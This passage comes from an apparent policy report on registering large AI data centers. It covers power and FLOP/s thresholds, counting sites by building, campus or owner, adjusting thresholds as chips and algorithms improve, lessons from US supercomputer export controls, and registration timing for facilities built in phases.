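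Measuring sites by their average power use would lower the count further. Epoch AI says AI data centers typically use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, so a site that could draw 60 MW would average 36 to 48 MW.

### Share of load and number of sites

One 1,000 MW campus uses as much power as fifty 20 MW data centers but needs only one registration. A threshold can therefore cover most of the load while exempting most sites. Grid planners care mainly about load, while the number of sites determines how much work a registry creates.

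NERC's calculation starts from 79,502 MW of data center load expected by the end of 2027, of which 41,827 MW is already active. A threshold of 50 MW at 100 kilovolts or above would capture 68,228 MW, or 86 percent. Raising the threshold to 75 MW would reduce that to 63,960 MW, or 80 percent.

NERC's presentation doesn't include the number of sites, but its load figures limit how many there could be. A 50 MW threshold would catch 4,268 MW more load than a 75 MW threshold. If all of that load is at sites between 50 and 75 MW, there are 57 to 85 of them. The 75 MW threshold would catch at most 852 sites, so the 50 MW threshold would catch no more than about 940. The true number is probably much lower, because many campuses are far larger than 75 MW.

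A 50 MW threshold would exempt the other 11,274 MW. If the exempt sites averaged 10 MW, there would be about 1,100 of them, more than the maximum number above the threshold, so they would make up more than half of all sites and 14 percent of the load.

The 95 percent figure for NERC's earlier 20 MW draft must also refer to load, although Uptime Institute seems to describe it as a share of data centers. Pilz and Heim estimated that the world had at least 10,000 data centers above 0.1 MW and at most 1,325 above 10 MW. A 20 MW threshold couldn't catch 95 percent of sites if most are 10 MW or smaller.

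If the 95 percent applies to the same total, NERC exempted about 7,300 MW, only 9 percent of the load, when it raised its threshold from 20 to 50 MW. Assuming the higher voltage threshold made no difference, that would be between 146 and 365 sites of 20 to 50 MW each.

NERC's figures are an imperfect guide for an AI registry because they cover every kind of data center, and nearly half the load they include didn't exist yet when NERC made the calculation. NERC also drew partly on a commercial list from the data company Aterio, so the figures depend on how well Aterio tracks small sites and unfinished projects.

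### Counting by building, campus or company

Under its own aggregation rule, Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they are near each other, usually less than 10 km apart, and share a hardware owner or a facility operator, even if no network connects them. Buildings A, B and C could therefore count as a single site with 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, because X owns the chips in A and C, and the landlord may operate both A and B.

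Counting each building separately would lower the number of registrations at some sites and raise it at others. Zhangbei's six buildings average 28 MW of IT load, so a 50 MW threshold would probably miss all of them. Epoch AI estimates a site load of 147 MW per building at Abilene, so the eight planned buildings would need eight registrations.

Combining nearby campuses lowers the count without exempting any of them. *Data Centers 2026*, by datacenterrichness, notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis groups Google's Omaha site with Council Bluffs, and Columbus with New Albany. Epoch AI lists all four separately, and each is above 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits. Counting each pair as one data center would reduce the June count from 24 to 22.

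Adding up capacity by company makes a much bigger difference. Epoch AI names eight companies as owners of 23 of the 24 sites and no owner for the last, which is in Malaysia.

| Owner | Sites above 10^20 FLOP/s, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Google | 7 |
| Meta | 4 |
| Microsoft | 4 |
| Amazon | 3 |
| SpaceXAI | 2 |
| CoreWeave | 1 |
| Fluidstack | 1 |
| Oracle | 1 |

If a registry added up each company's sites and required the company to list them all, these eight companies would also have to register ten smaller sites on the June list. Eight filings would then cover 33 known sites, and probably many more that Epoch AI hasn't found. Epoch AI estimates that five of the companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. The 14 sites known to exceed 10^20 three months later held 19 percent. Part of that gap exists because Epoch AI's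 list is missing some sites, but company totals would still cover more capacity with fewer filings.

Counting only owners would leave out Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the most important developers. In the June list, Anthropic uses six of the 24 sites and OpenAI uses five, but neither owns any.

### How the count has grown

When President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, probably few companies, if any, had a single site with 10^20 FLOP/s. Colossus 1 in Memphis was the first site on Epoch AI's list to come close. It reached about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, which is about 1 percent short of the threshold at 16 bits. The site had doubled in size by February 2025.

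By the end of March 2026, 14 known sites were above the threshold, and ten more had passed it by June 11. The eight named owners were still within BIS's 2024 estimate of zero to 15 companies, although that estimate also covered companies that had to report models.

Nine more sites on the June list were due to reach about 100,000 H100-equivalents by December 1, which would bring the total to 33. At least one probably fell behind. Epoch AI had expected a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to reach 990,000 by mid-November, but the site wasn't among the five largest at the end of the month, when the fifth-largest had 769,000.

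Even the largest site is hard to identify. In September, Colossus 2, also in Memphis, had an estimated 946 MW of IT load. By November 6, Epoch AI ranked Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana first, with 1,037 MW. At the end of November, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 first again, with 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, nearly 15 times the number needed for 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits.

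## How should thresholds change as chips improve?

A threshold in megawatts has to fall by about a quarter a year to keep covering the same amount of computing. A threshold in FLOP/s can stay the same, though it will cover smaller buildings every year. If drafters want to cover every site where someone could train a model of a given ability, either threshold has to fall much faster, and within a few years it would be too low to enforce.

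### Three trends

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the dense 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-center chips doubled every 1.43 years, or grew 62 percent a year. Some earlier studies found rates 26 to 37 percentage points lower, partly because they gave more weight to chips that few AI companies use. Part of the gain comes from larger chips, since Nvidia's 2024 design joins two pieces of silicon in one processor. If the trend continues, in five years a threshold of 20,000 accelerators will exempt sites with 11 times as much computing power as the sites it exempts today.

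Computing per watt grows more slowly, because faster chips also draw more power. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that it improves by roughly 40 percent a year. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that energy per operation fell by 31 percent a year at 16 bits and by 42 percent at the lowest precision each chip supports. The table converts these estimates to growth in computing per watt.

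| Source | What it measures | Growth a year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Leading AI supercomputers, 16-bit | 1.34 times | 4.3 times |
| Epoch AI | AI hardware | 1.40 times | 5.4 times |
| Zheng and colleagues | Chips, 16-bit | 1.45 times | 6.4 times |
| Zheng and colleagues | Chips, lowest precision | 1.72 times | 15 times |

The first estimate suits a registry best because it covers whole systems, including cooling. Its 90 percent confidence interval runs from 1.25 to 1.43. The 16-bit estimate for chips includes a one-time jump, because it starts with a 2016 model that lacked the specialized matrix units Nvidia introduced a year later. Between Nvidia's A100 in 2020 and its B200 in 2024, computing per watt grew by a factor of only 1.31 a year. Much of the growth in the lowest-precision estimate comes from new 8-bit and 4-bit modes, and Del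 Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that bit lengths could keep falling this way.

The third trend is in software. Developers keep finding better model designs and training methods, so they need less computing to reach a given ability. If that requirement falls by a factor of three each year, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

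Estimates of this rate vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a factor of 2 to 6 per year, based on a 2024 study, while *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3 to 60. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found anything from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, using a method it describes as quite unreliable. Three estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) fall between 2.8 and 4, so a factor of 3 per year is a reasonable working figure.

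The rate may be lower for small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and training data.

### How far a fixed threshold drifts

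The power a site needs to reach a fixed speed falls each year:

power after *t* years = F ÷ (e × g^t)

Here F is the speed threshold, e is today's speed per watt and g is the yearly growth in computing per watt. Building A has 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s and a site load of 45 MW, so e is about 1.1 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt. The next table uses this value of e and sets g to 1.34. Its last column assumes the chips deliver 40 percent of their peak speed.

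| Years from now | Power needed for 10^20 FLOP/s | Peak speed of a 50 MW site (FLOP/s) | Time for that site to complete 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 MW | 5.6 × 10^19 | 52 days |
| 2 | 50 MW | 10^20 | 29 days |
| 5 | 21 MW | 2.4 × 10^20 | 12 days |
| 10 | 5 MW | 10^21 | 3 days |

Today a 50 MW threshold is stricter than a 10^20 FLOP/s threshold for buildings of this type. The two will match in about two years, and after that the FLOP/s threshold will be stricter. In seven and a half years it will cover 10 MW buildings, and below that size satellite searches become unreliable.

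A fixed 50 MW threshold has the opposite problem. After five years, it would exempt sites with 4.3 times as much computing as it does now, or between 3.1 and 6 times using the confidence interval. This applies only to sites with new chips, because an older site doesn't get faster until the operator replaces its hardware.

A fixed speed threshold also means more registrations over time. The world's AI computing capacity in September 2026 was enough for at most about 310 sites of 10^20 FLOP/s. If capacity keeps growing 2.6 times a year, the latest rate in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, it will be enough for at most about 2,100 such sites by September 2028.

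### Should the threshold track what models can do?

If the computing needed to train a model with a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 4 × 10^23 in five years. That is slightly less than was used for Covenant-72B, a model trained over the internet.

Because hardware also improves, the power needed to train such a model in a given time falls by a factor of 3 × 1.34, or about four, each year. A job that needs a 90 MW site today would fit into 10 MW after 19 months. After five years it would need about 86 kW, less than a single current rack uses.

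*The Closing Window* therefore argues that regulators must lower their thresholds, but that limits on computing would probably become unworkable if this progress continued. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise expect the search for hidden facilities to stop working as thresholds fall. Lowering the threshold can thus keep a registry useful for a few more years, but no registry of buildings can keep up with this trend for long.

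A registry could instead aim to find the leading developers, whose sites are growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, the power capacity of the largest data center has grown by a factor of 2.3 a year since mid-2024. Because chips are also becoming more efficient, its computing capacity grows about threefold each year. A threshold set as a share of the largest site would have to rise at that rate.

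| What drafters want to keep constant | Threshold in FLOP/s | Threshold in megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the smallest registered building | Raise by a third a year | Leave unchanged |
| Computing in that building | Leave unchanged | Lower by a quarter a year |
| Ability of the models someone could train there | Divide by 3 a year | Divide by 4 a year |
| Size relative to the largest site | Multiply by 3 a year | Multiply by 2.3 a year |

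Keeping the threshold at a constant amount of computing is the best compromise for a registry of places that could train dangerous models. Raising it as the largest sites grow would exempt buildings that become more useful for training every year.

### How the United States adjusted its limits on supercomputers

US officials faced the same problem when they controlled exports of fast computers, which foreign governments could use to design weapons. They required a license for computers above a speed limit, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) trace how the limit changed in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. The table's figures from 1996 onward are the limits for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia.

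| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling every year on average, but ordinary computers kept catching up with it. Most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many of them would have needed a license under the 1996 limit.

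#### Why officials kept falling behind

Officials set the August 2000 export limit using the industry's forecasts for only the next six months, according to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by GAO, the audit agency that works for Congress. Manufacturers expected to sell 26,000 MTOPS machines widely by early 2001, so officials set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS. The government tripled that limit five months later.

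Forecasts also overestimated how soon powerful servers would be widely available. The government justified the 2002 increase by predicting that ten companies would soon sell servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one of the ten, Unisys, was making them that May. Officials had relied on what the industry told them instead of doing their own formal study.

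A defense act passed in 1997 slowed some changes by requiring the president to send Congress a justification and then wait six months before raising the level at which exporters had to give advance notice. Congress later shortened the wait to 60 days. The August 2000 license limit took effect immediately, but the notice level stayed at 12,500 MTOPS until February 2001. Until then, an exporter selling a 20,000 MTOPS computer to China no longer needed a license by default but still had to notify the government.

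The limit's most serious weakness was that it applied to individual machines. By 2000, engineers had linked ordinary computers into clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit. The rule had no way to add up the performance of linked machines, so changing the limit couldn't fix the problem.

#### The change of measure in 2006

MTOPS had also become a poor measure. It depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored the speed of memory and of the links between machines. It also counted calculations on short numbers, which cheap processors could by then do quickly to handle video and sound. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) estimates that counting these calculations overstated the processors' scientific capability by up to a factor of two.

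The agency considered counting processors, or including memory and network speed, but found that every alternative was hard to define or required more confidential data. It chose a measure based only on 64-bit calculations. Officials multiplied a computer's peak speed by 0.9 if it used vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 if it didn't. The new limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, so a computer needed a license above a peak speed of 0.83 trillion operations per second with vector processors, or 2.5 trillion without them.

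The 2006 measure suited the scientific computing of its time, but it ignores calculations on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which make up most of an AI chip's work. Total processing performance, the agency's current measure for AI chips, includes them. A registry should therefore review its unit of measurement as well as its threshold.

The 2006 rule also corrected a mistake in another part of the regulations. A provision on how officials processed license applications contained its own limit of 500 MTOPS, which the agency admitted it had "repeatedly overlooked" while raising the main limit. Drafters can avoid this by stating a threshold once and referring to it everywhere else.

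The limit kept rising under the new measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security raised it again after an international meeting in December 2009, and the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) announced another increase.

### Ways to update a threshold

| Method | Can operators predict the threshold? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in law | Yes | Drifts until lawmakers act |
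| Preset schedule | Yes | Depends on a forecast |
| Index of chip efficiency | Roughly | Disputes over what the index measures |
| Largest sites | No | Requires a complete list of sites |
| Agency revision | Only with advance notice | Depends on the agency's diligence |

Fixing a number in law works acceptably for a FLOP/s threshold that drafters want to keep constant, but lawmakers should avoid writing a technical unit into the law. The 1997 act referred to the old measure of computer performance, so McLoughlin and Fergusson warned that replacing that measure might need Congress's approval.

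A preset schedule works well for a threshold set in megawatts. A 50 MW threshold that fell by 25 percent a year would reach 12 MW after five years. If computing per watt grew at the low or high end of the confidence interval, a site at the threshold would then have 29 percent less or 38 percent more computing than intended. Scheduling for software progress risks much larger errors. If drafters assumed a threefold improvement each year and the true rate was twofold or sixfold, the threshold after five years would be 8 times too low or 32 times too high.

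An index would correct the forecast as new chips came out. Each year the authority could divide the threshold by the growth in computing per watt of newly sold accelerators. But the result depends on the numerical precision at which computing is measured. With the two rates from Zheng and colleagues, a 50 MW threshold would fall to 7.8 MW at 16 bits and to 3.3 MW at the lowest precision. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) notes that chips' performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as a new generation took over. If efficiency moves in similar jumps, averaging the growth over three years would make the index steadier.

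A rule could cover the 50 largest sites, or the largest sites that together hold 80 percent of capacity. This keeps the authority's work manageable, but an operator can't tell whether it must register without knowing how large everyone else's sites are. The authority would first need a notice from every site above some lower threshold. A site could also drop off the list just because others had grown.

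An agency that can change a threshold can respond to surprises that a formula doesn't cover. The EU AI Act takes this approach with its threshold of 10^25 operations for training a model. Al Ramiah and colleagues explain that the European Commission can change the figure through a delegated act, a type of regulation that doesn't need full approval by Parliament. The Commission appears not to have used this power so far.

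Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel meet regularly to revise such thresholds, using broad tests of what models can do. If a new model matched an older one's results with a third of the computing, the panel could lower the threshold accordingly. They would add a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise. This approach makes more sense for a limit on training runs than for a registry of buildings.

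### Who should decide, and when do sites leave?

Lawmakers could set the registry's purpose and a default rule for the threshold, such as holding it constant in FLOP/s or lowering a megawatt threshold by 25 percent a year until it reaches 10 MW. The agency could depart from the default if it published its reasons.

The agency should base those reasons on questions it can answer. The 1997 act required the president to address all potential military uses of computers at each new limit. The August 2000 report covered 22 of the 172 known uses, and the Defense Department later called a complete analysis impractical. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) couldn't determine why officials had chosen 0.75 over other limits, because they hadn't documented their steps. An agency running a registry could more easily publish how many sites a threshold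 covers, how much power the smallest site draws and how quickly that site could complete a training run of 10^26 operations.

Operators need notice when a threshold falls, but an increase can take effect immediately. Six months' notice should be enough for them to file an address and a capacity. A preset schedule gives developers much more notice. For example, a developer planning a 40 MW site to open in two years would already know that the threshold would be 28 MW by then.

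If a threshold rises, sites already in the registry should stay there. The 2006 change to US export controls on computers shows what can happen otherwise. Since 2002, the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers for export with extensive conditions. Under the new limit, 28 of them would have qualified for export without a license or conditions. The Defense Department argued that computers last only three to six years and that many of these were becoming obsolete. GAO replied that a machine the US government no longer finds useful could still have military value for another country.

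The same applies to data centers. A site's training capacity doesn't shrink when newer sites overtake it, and better software lets its operator do more with the same chips. The authority could reduce the operator's duty to a yearly confirmation and remove the site from the register once the operator shows that the accelerators are gone. The case for letting sites leave when the threshold rises is stronger under a rule with heavier duties, such as NERC's.

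## When must a facility built in phases register?

A developer should have to register a facility built in phases when construction starts, based on its planned full capacity, and then update the entry as each phase opens. A request for a grid connection comes earlier, but many requests never lead to a building. If registration waits until metered demand exceeds the threshold, the site could already have been used to train a large model.

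### The life of a large site

A developer usually secures land and asks a utility for power before choosing chips. In November, PJM proposed reviewing such requests and those from power plants in a single one-year process (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, shows how the later stages can go. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* reconstructs those stages from satellite images, permits and company statements, so several of the dates are estimates.

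| Date | Event | IT load in operation |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Land clearing begins for Buildings 1 and 2 | None |
| June 2025 | Oracle begins delivering racks of Nvidia chips | None |
| September 2025 | Building 1 fully operational | 103 MW |
| December 2025 | Building 2 | 206 MW |
| May 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 | 412 MW |
| September 2026 | Buildings 5 and 6 | 618 MW |
| November 2026 | Buildings 7 and 8 | 824 MW |

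The first building took 16 months from land clearing to full operation, and the whole campus took 29. One of the site's substations is older than the AI project. It dates from 2022, two years before the land clearing.

Epoch AI assumes that a data center building starts operating 150 days after its roof is completed, unless the cooling or power equipment is late. For Vantage's ten-building Shackelford site, it adds six months to each building's listed completion date. An authority that monitored building permits and satellite images would therefore have about five months' warning even if the developer reported nothing.

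The last stage is replacing the chips. Large cloud companies write off the cost of their servers over about five or six years, though they may replace AI chips sooner.

Abilene's Building 1 alone exceeded both the 50 MW and 10^20 FLOP/s thresholds. The campus then grew eightfold in 13 months, the longest interval between data updates in NERC's draft standards. An owner who filed in late September 2025 and waited 13 months would have left 103 MW on record while the campus grew to 618 MW. The draft avoids this by also requiring an update after any "qualified change". Meier explains that regional planning bodies would define and publish what counts as one.

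### Possible moments for registration

An authority can learn from a grid request where a site might be and how much power it might use, often years ahead. But many requests are speculative. Developers had asked the utility AEP Ohio for about 30,000 MW for data centers. In July 2025, Ohio regulators approved a tariff that makes large new data centers pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, even if they don't use it. Requests then fell to about 13,000 MW, which suggests that developers had no firm plans for more than half of the capacity.

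Sites that do get built may also use less power than their developers requested. In its 2025 forecast, the Texas grid operator ERCOT counted planned data centers at about half their requested power, based on what earlier sites had drawn.

If a facility registers at the start of construction, the authority learns its location, the owner of the building and the planned power. At Abilene, that would have been 16 months before the first building was fully running. The developer has also spent a lot of money by then, so fewer plans fail, though nobody seems to have counted how many do. Plans still change. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene after construction on the campus had begun. Delays are also common. In April 2026, Epoch AI moved its estimate for Buildings 7 and 8 from July to November, according to its *Changelog*.

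The earliest the authority could calculate computing speed is when the chips are ordered. The first racks reached Abilene about three months before Building 1 was fully operational, and Oracle must have ordered them earlier. But an order may not show where the chips will be installed.

Requiring registration at first power leaves little doubt that the site exists. The rule needs to define first power, because some companies call a site operational when it starts drawing power and others when its computers are online. First power also comes too early to show how large a phased site will become, unless the rule counts planned capacity.

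Waiting until the site crosses the threshold in operation produces almost no false entries, but the authority gets no warning at all.

### How existing rules and proposals answer

Executive Order 14110 applied to entities that "acquire, develop, or possess" a large cluster. Possession begins when the machines are on site. "Develop" could include construction, but the order didn't specify at what stage an unfinished cluster counted. The 2024 draft regulation was clearer because it would have required quarterly notices to include activities planned for the following six months.

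NERC's August draft, as quoted by Brinckman, uses the phrase "total connected Load". Read literally, that phrase means a site that plans 100 MW but has connected only 40 MW doesn't have to register. That fits poorly with NERC's draft standards, which require owners to cooperate with studies of new sites before those sites connect. Utilities can make cooperation a condition of the connection, but NERC couldn't enforce its standard against a developer that wasn't yet in its registry.

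Representative Eugene Vindman's Data Center Oversight Act, introduced in the House on October 29, would require the Energy Information Administration to collect and publish information about proposed data centers as well as existing ones (Edwards, 2026, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*). Operators would have to disclose who owns a site and how much energy and water it uses.

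For a proposed site, those figures can only be forecasts. Companies that filed incomplete or misleading reports could be fined up to $1 million a day, so the law should distinguish a forecast that turned out wrong from one that was misleading when filed. It should also define "proposed". A good starting point would be the list of events in the *AI Data Center Site Selection Transparency Act*, which includes a binding land contract and a power agreement.

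### When construction begins in air law

Air law has long had to define when construction starts, because a company needs a permit before it may "begin actual construction" of a major source of air pollution. The current rule bars permanent work on an emissions unit until the company has that permit, including work on foundations, building supports and underground pipework, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Seeks to Loosen Air Permitting to Speed Up Data Centers* (2026).

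EPA wants to move that point. It previewed the change in guidance in September 2025, according to Perkins Coie's *Accelerating AI Infrastructure*, and proposed a rule in May 2026. EPA (2026) says the rule would let companies build parts that emit nothing, such as certain cement pads, wiring and piping, before they have a permit. A data center developer could start building much of the site while its generator permit was pending.

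The change makes some sense for air permits, because an empty building emits no pollution, but copying it for a registry would be a mistake. If the definition referred to accelerators instead of emitting equipment, a developer could finish the whole building and register only when workers began installing racks. At Abilene, that would have cut the warning from 16 months to about three.

Construction has "commenced" under the existing air regulations once the owner has its permits and has either begun continuous work on the site or signed contracts that it can't cancel without substantial loss. The contract test would suit a registry well because it covers a developer who has bought transformers and turbines but hasn't yet cleared any land. Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Proposes Rule to Redefine “Begin Actual Construction”* notes that EPA's proposal would add a new definition of "commence construction",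 so drafters should check which definition they are copying.

A single air permit can cover every phase of a project. Work on each phase must start within 18 months of the date approved for it, or the permission for that phase can lapse. The permitting authority also reviews the choice of pollution controls again before each independent phase. A registry could similarly remove planned capacity if the developer hadn't started work on it within 18 months of the stated date, which would clear out abandoned plans. It could also have the developer name the chips for each phase only after choosing them.

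### A site that grows by 20 MW every six months

Suppose a developer asks for 100 MW of grid capacity on July 1, 2027, and starts construction on September 1, 2028. The first 20 MW starts running on January 1, 2030, 16 months after construction begins, as at Abilene. Another 20 MW follows every six months until the site reaches 100 MW in January 2032. The developer orders the chips for each phase six months before it opens, and the equipment counts as connected on the day the phase opens. Peak demand is 80 percent of connected load, the same ratio as at building D.

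The site passes 50 MW of connected load on January 1, 2031, when the third phase brings it to 60 MW. The table applies a 50 MW threshold to every rule, including those that originally used computing speed.

| What triggers registration | Registration date | Compared with passing 50 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Grid request for 50 MW or more | July 1, 2027 | 42 months before |
| Start of construction, counting planned capacity | September 1, 2028 | 28 months before |
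| First power, counting planned capacity | January 1, 2030 | 12 months before |
| Chips ordered for 50 MW or more | July 1, 2030 | 6 months before |
| Quarterly notice under the 2024 draft | July 15, 2030 | 5.5 months before |
| Possession under the 2023 order | January 1, 2031 | Same day |
| Connected load under NERC's August draft | January 1, 2031 | Same day |
| Measured peak demand | July 1, 2031 | 6 months after |

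The Vindman bill could apply as early as the grid request if a request is enough to make a site "proposed".

Measured demand triggers registration last because 80 percent of 60 MW is only 48 MW. In the six months before the fourth phase opens, a 60 MW site with the accelerators from the example could complete four consecutive training runs of 10^26 operations each without having to register.

If the developer ran out of money after the second phase, the site would stop at 40 MW. The first three rules would then have produced an unnecessary entry, which the authority could correct with one form. At least a year's warning is worth that small burden. The case for waiting to register is stronger under NERC's rules, which impose heavier duties.

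Counting planned capacity only at the start of construction can still miss a developer who honestly plans 40 MW and later decides to add a third phase. The rule should apply again whenever work starts on a phase that would bring the total to the threshold. The landlord can file this first entry in megawatts, since the tenant and the chips may be unknown. The company that controls the chips can add their computing speed when they arrive.

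### Replacing old chips with faster ones

An operator can increase a building's computing speed without adding power. Suppose a building has an IT load of 36 MW, all from H100 servers. It holds about 28,000 H100s, with a combined peak of 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s. If the operator replaces them with the accelerators from the example, the same power supports 20,000 chips with a combined peak of 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

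The building now has 29 percent fewer chips and the same number of megawatts, but it is nearly 80 percent faster. If computing per watt keeps growing by 34 percent a year, chips bought about two and a half years later would take the building past 10^20 FLOP/s.

A rule based on computing speed therefore has to apply to chip replacements as well as new buildings. It could require operators to report, before the new chips start running, any change that raises a site's specified peak speed by more than 20 percent. Operators should also report where the old chips went, since 28,000 H100s can still provide a lot of computing power at another site.

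Replacing equipment also matters for the grid, because new equipment may react differently to a voltage dip even if it draws the same power. Under NERC's draft, each regional planning body's definition would determine whether new chips are a qualified change, so the same replacement could require an update in one region but not another.

### Temporary drops and new owners

Replacing chips can temporarily take a site below the threshold. If the operator of a 60 MW site removes 20 MW of old servers and needs three months to install new ones, the site falls to 40 MW during that time. Removing the site from the registry and then adding it again would create extra work and leave a gap in the record.

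A lower threshold for leaving the registry would prevent this. A site could enter at 50 MW and leave only after 12 months below 40 MW, with evidence that it had removed the equipment and not just switched it off.

When a site is sold, its entry and ID number should stay with the building. The buyer could have 30 days to confirm the details, and the seller should also report the sale so that the authority notices if the buyer fails to confirm.

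A sale can also change who has to register if the rule adds up each company's chips. Suppose cloud company X sells building C and its chips to company Y, which already has the chips in B. X's total falls from 10^20 to 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and Y's rises from 5 × 10^19 to 10^20. If the threshold is "at least 10^20", Y now has to register, although no chips have moved. X could leave the registry at once, because the record of the sale shows where the capacity went. A long lease that transfers control of the chips should have the same effect as a sale.

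### Sites that exist when the rule begins

A new rule needs a deadline for sites already running. When NERC extended its registry to certain smaller solar, wind and battery plants, it asked FERC to approve a list of the standards that would apply to them from May 15, 2026, according to Steptoe. Under NERC's *Implementation Plan* for the related definitions, they took effect on the first day of the calendar quarter after government approval took effect. If NERC used the same wording for data centers and approval took effect in February 2027, the definitions would apply from April 1.

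The date the registry criteria will take effect is still uncertain. A course listing for the DISTRIBUTECH conference gave an expected date of January 1, 2027, but it uses the category name from the April draft. Brinckman estimates approval in the first quarter, which makes a later date more likely.

According to Meier, NERC's engineers are considering different effective dates for the later ride-through standard, which would give more time to sites that are already operating or have signed a connection agreement. That is reasonable, because staying connected during a voltage dip may require new equipment or settings.

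Reporting an address and a capacity requires no changes to the building, so 90 days should be enough for a basic registry. Sites under construction should have the same deadline. A permanent exemption for existing sites would defeat the registry's purpose, since data centers that were already active made up more than half of the load NERC expects by the end of 2027.
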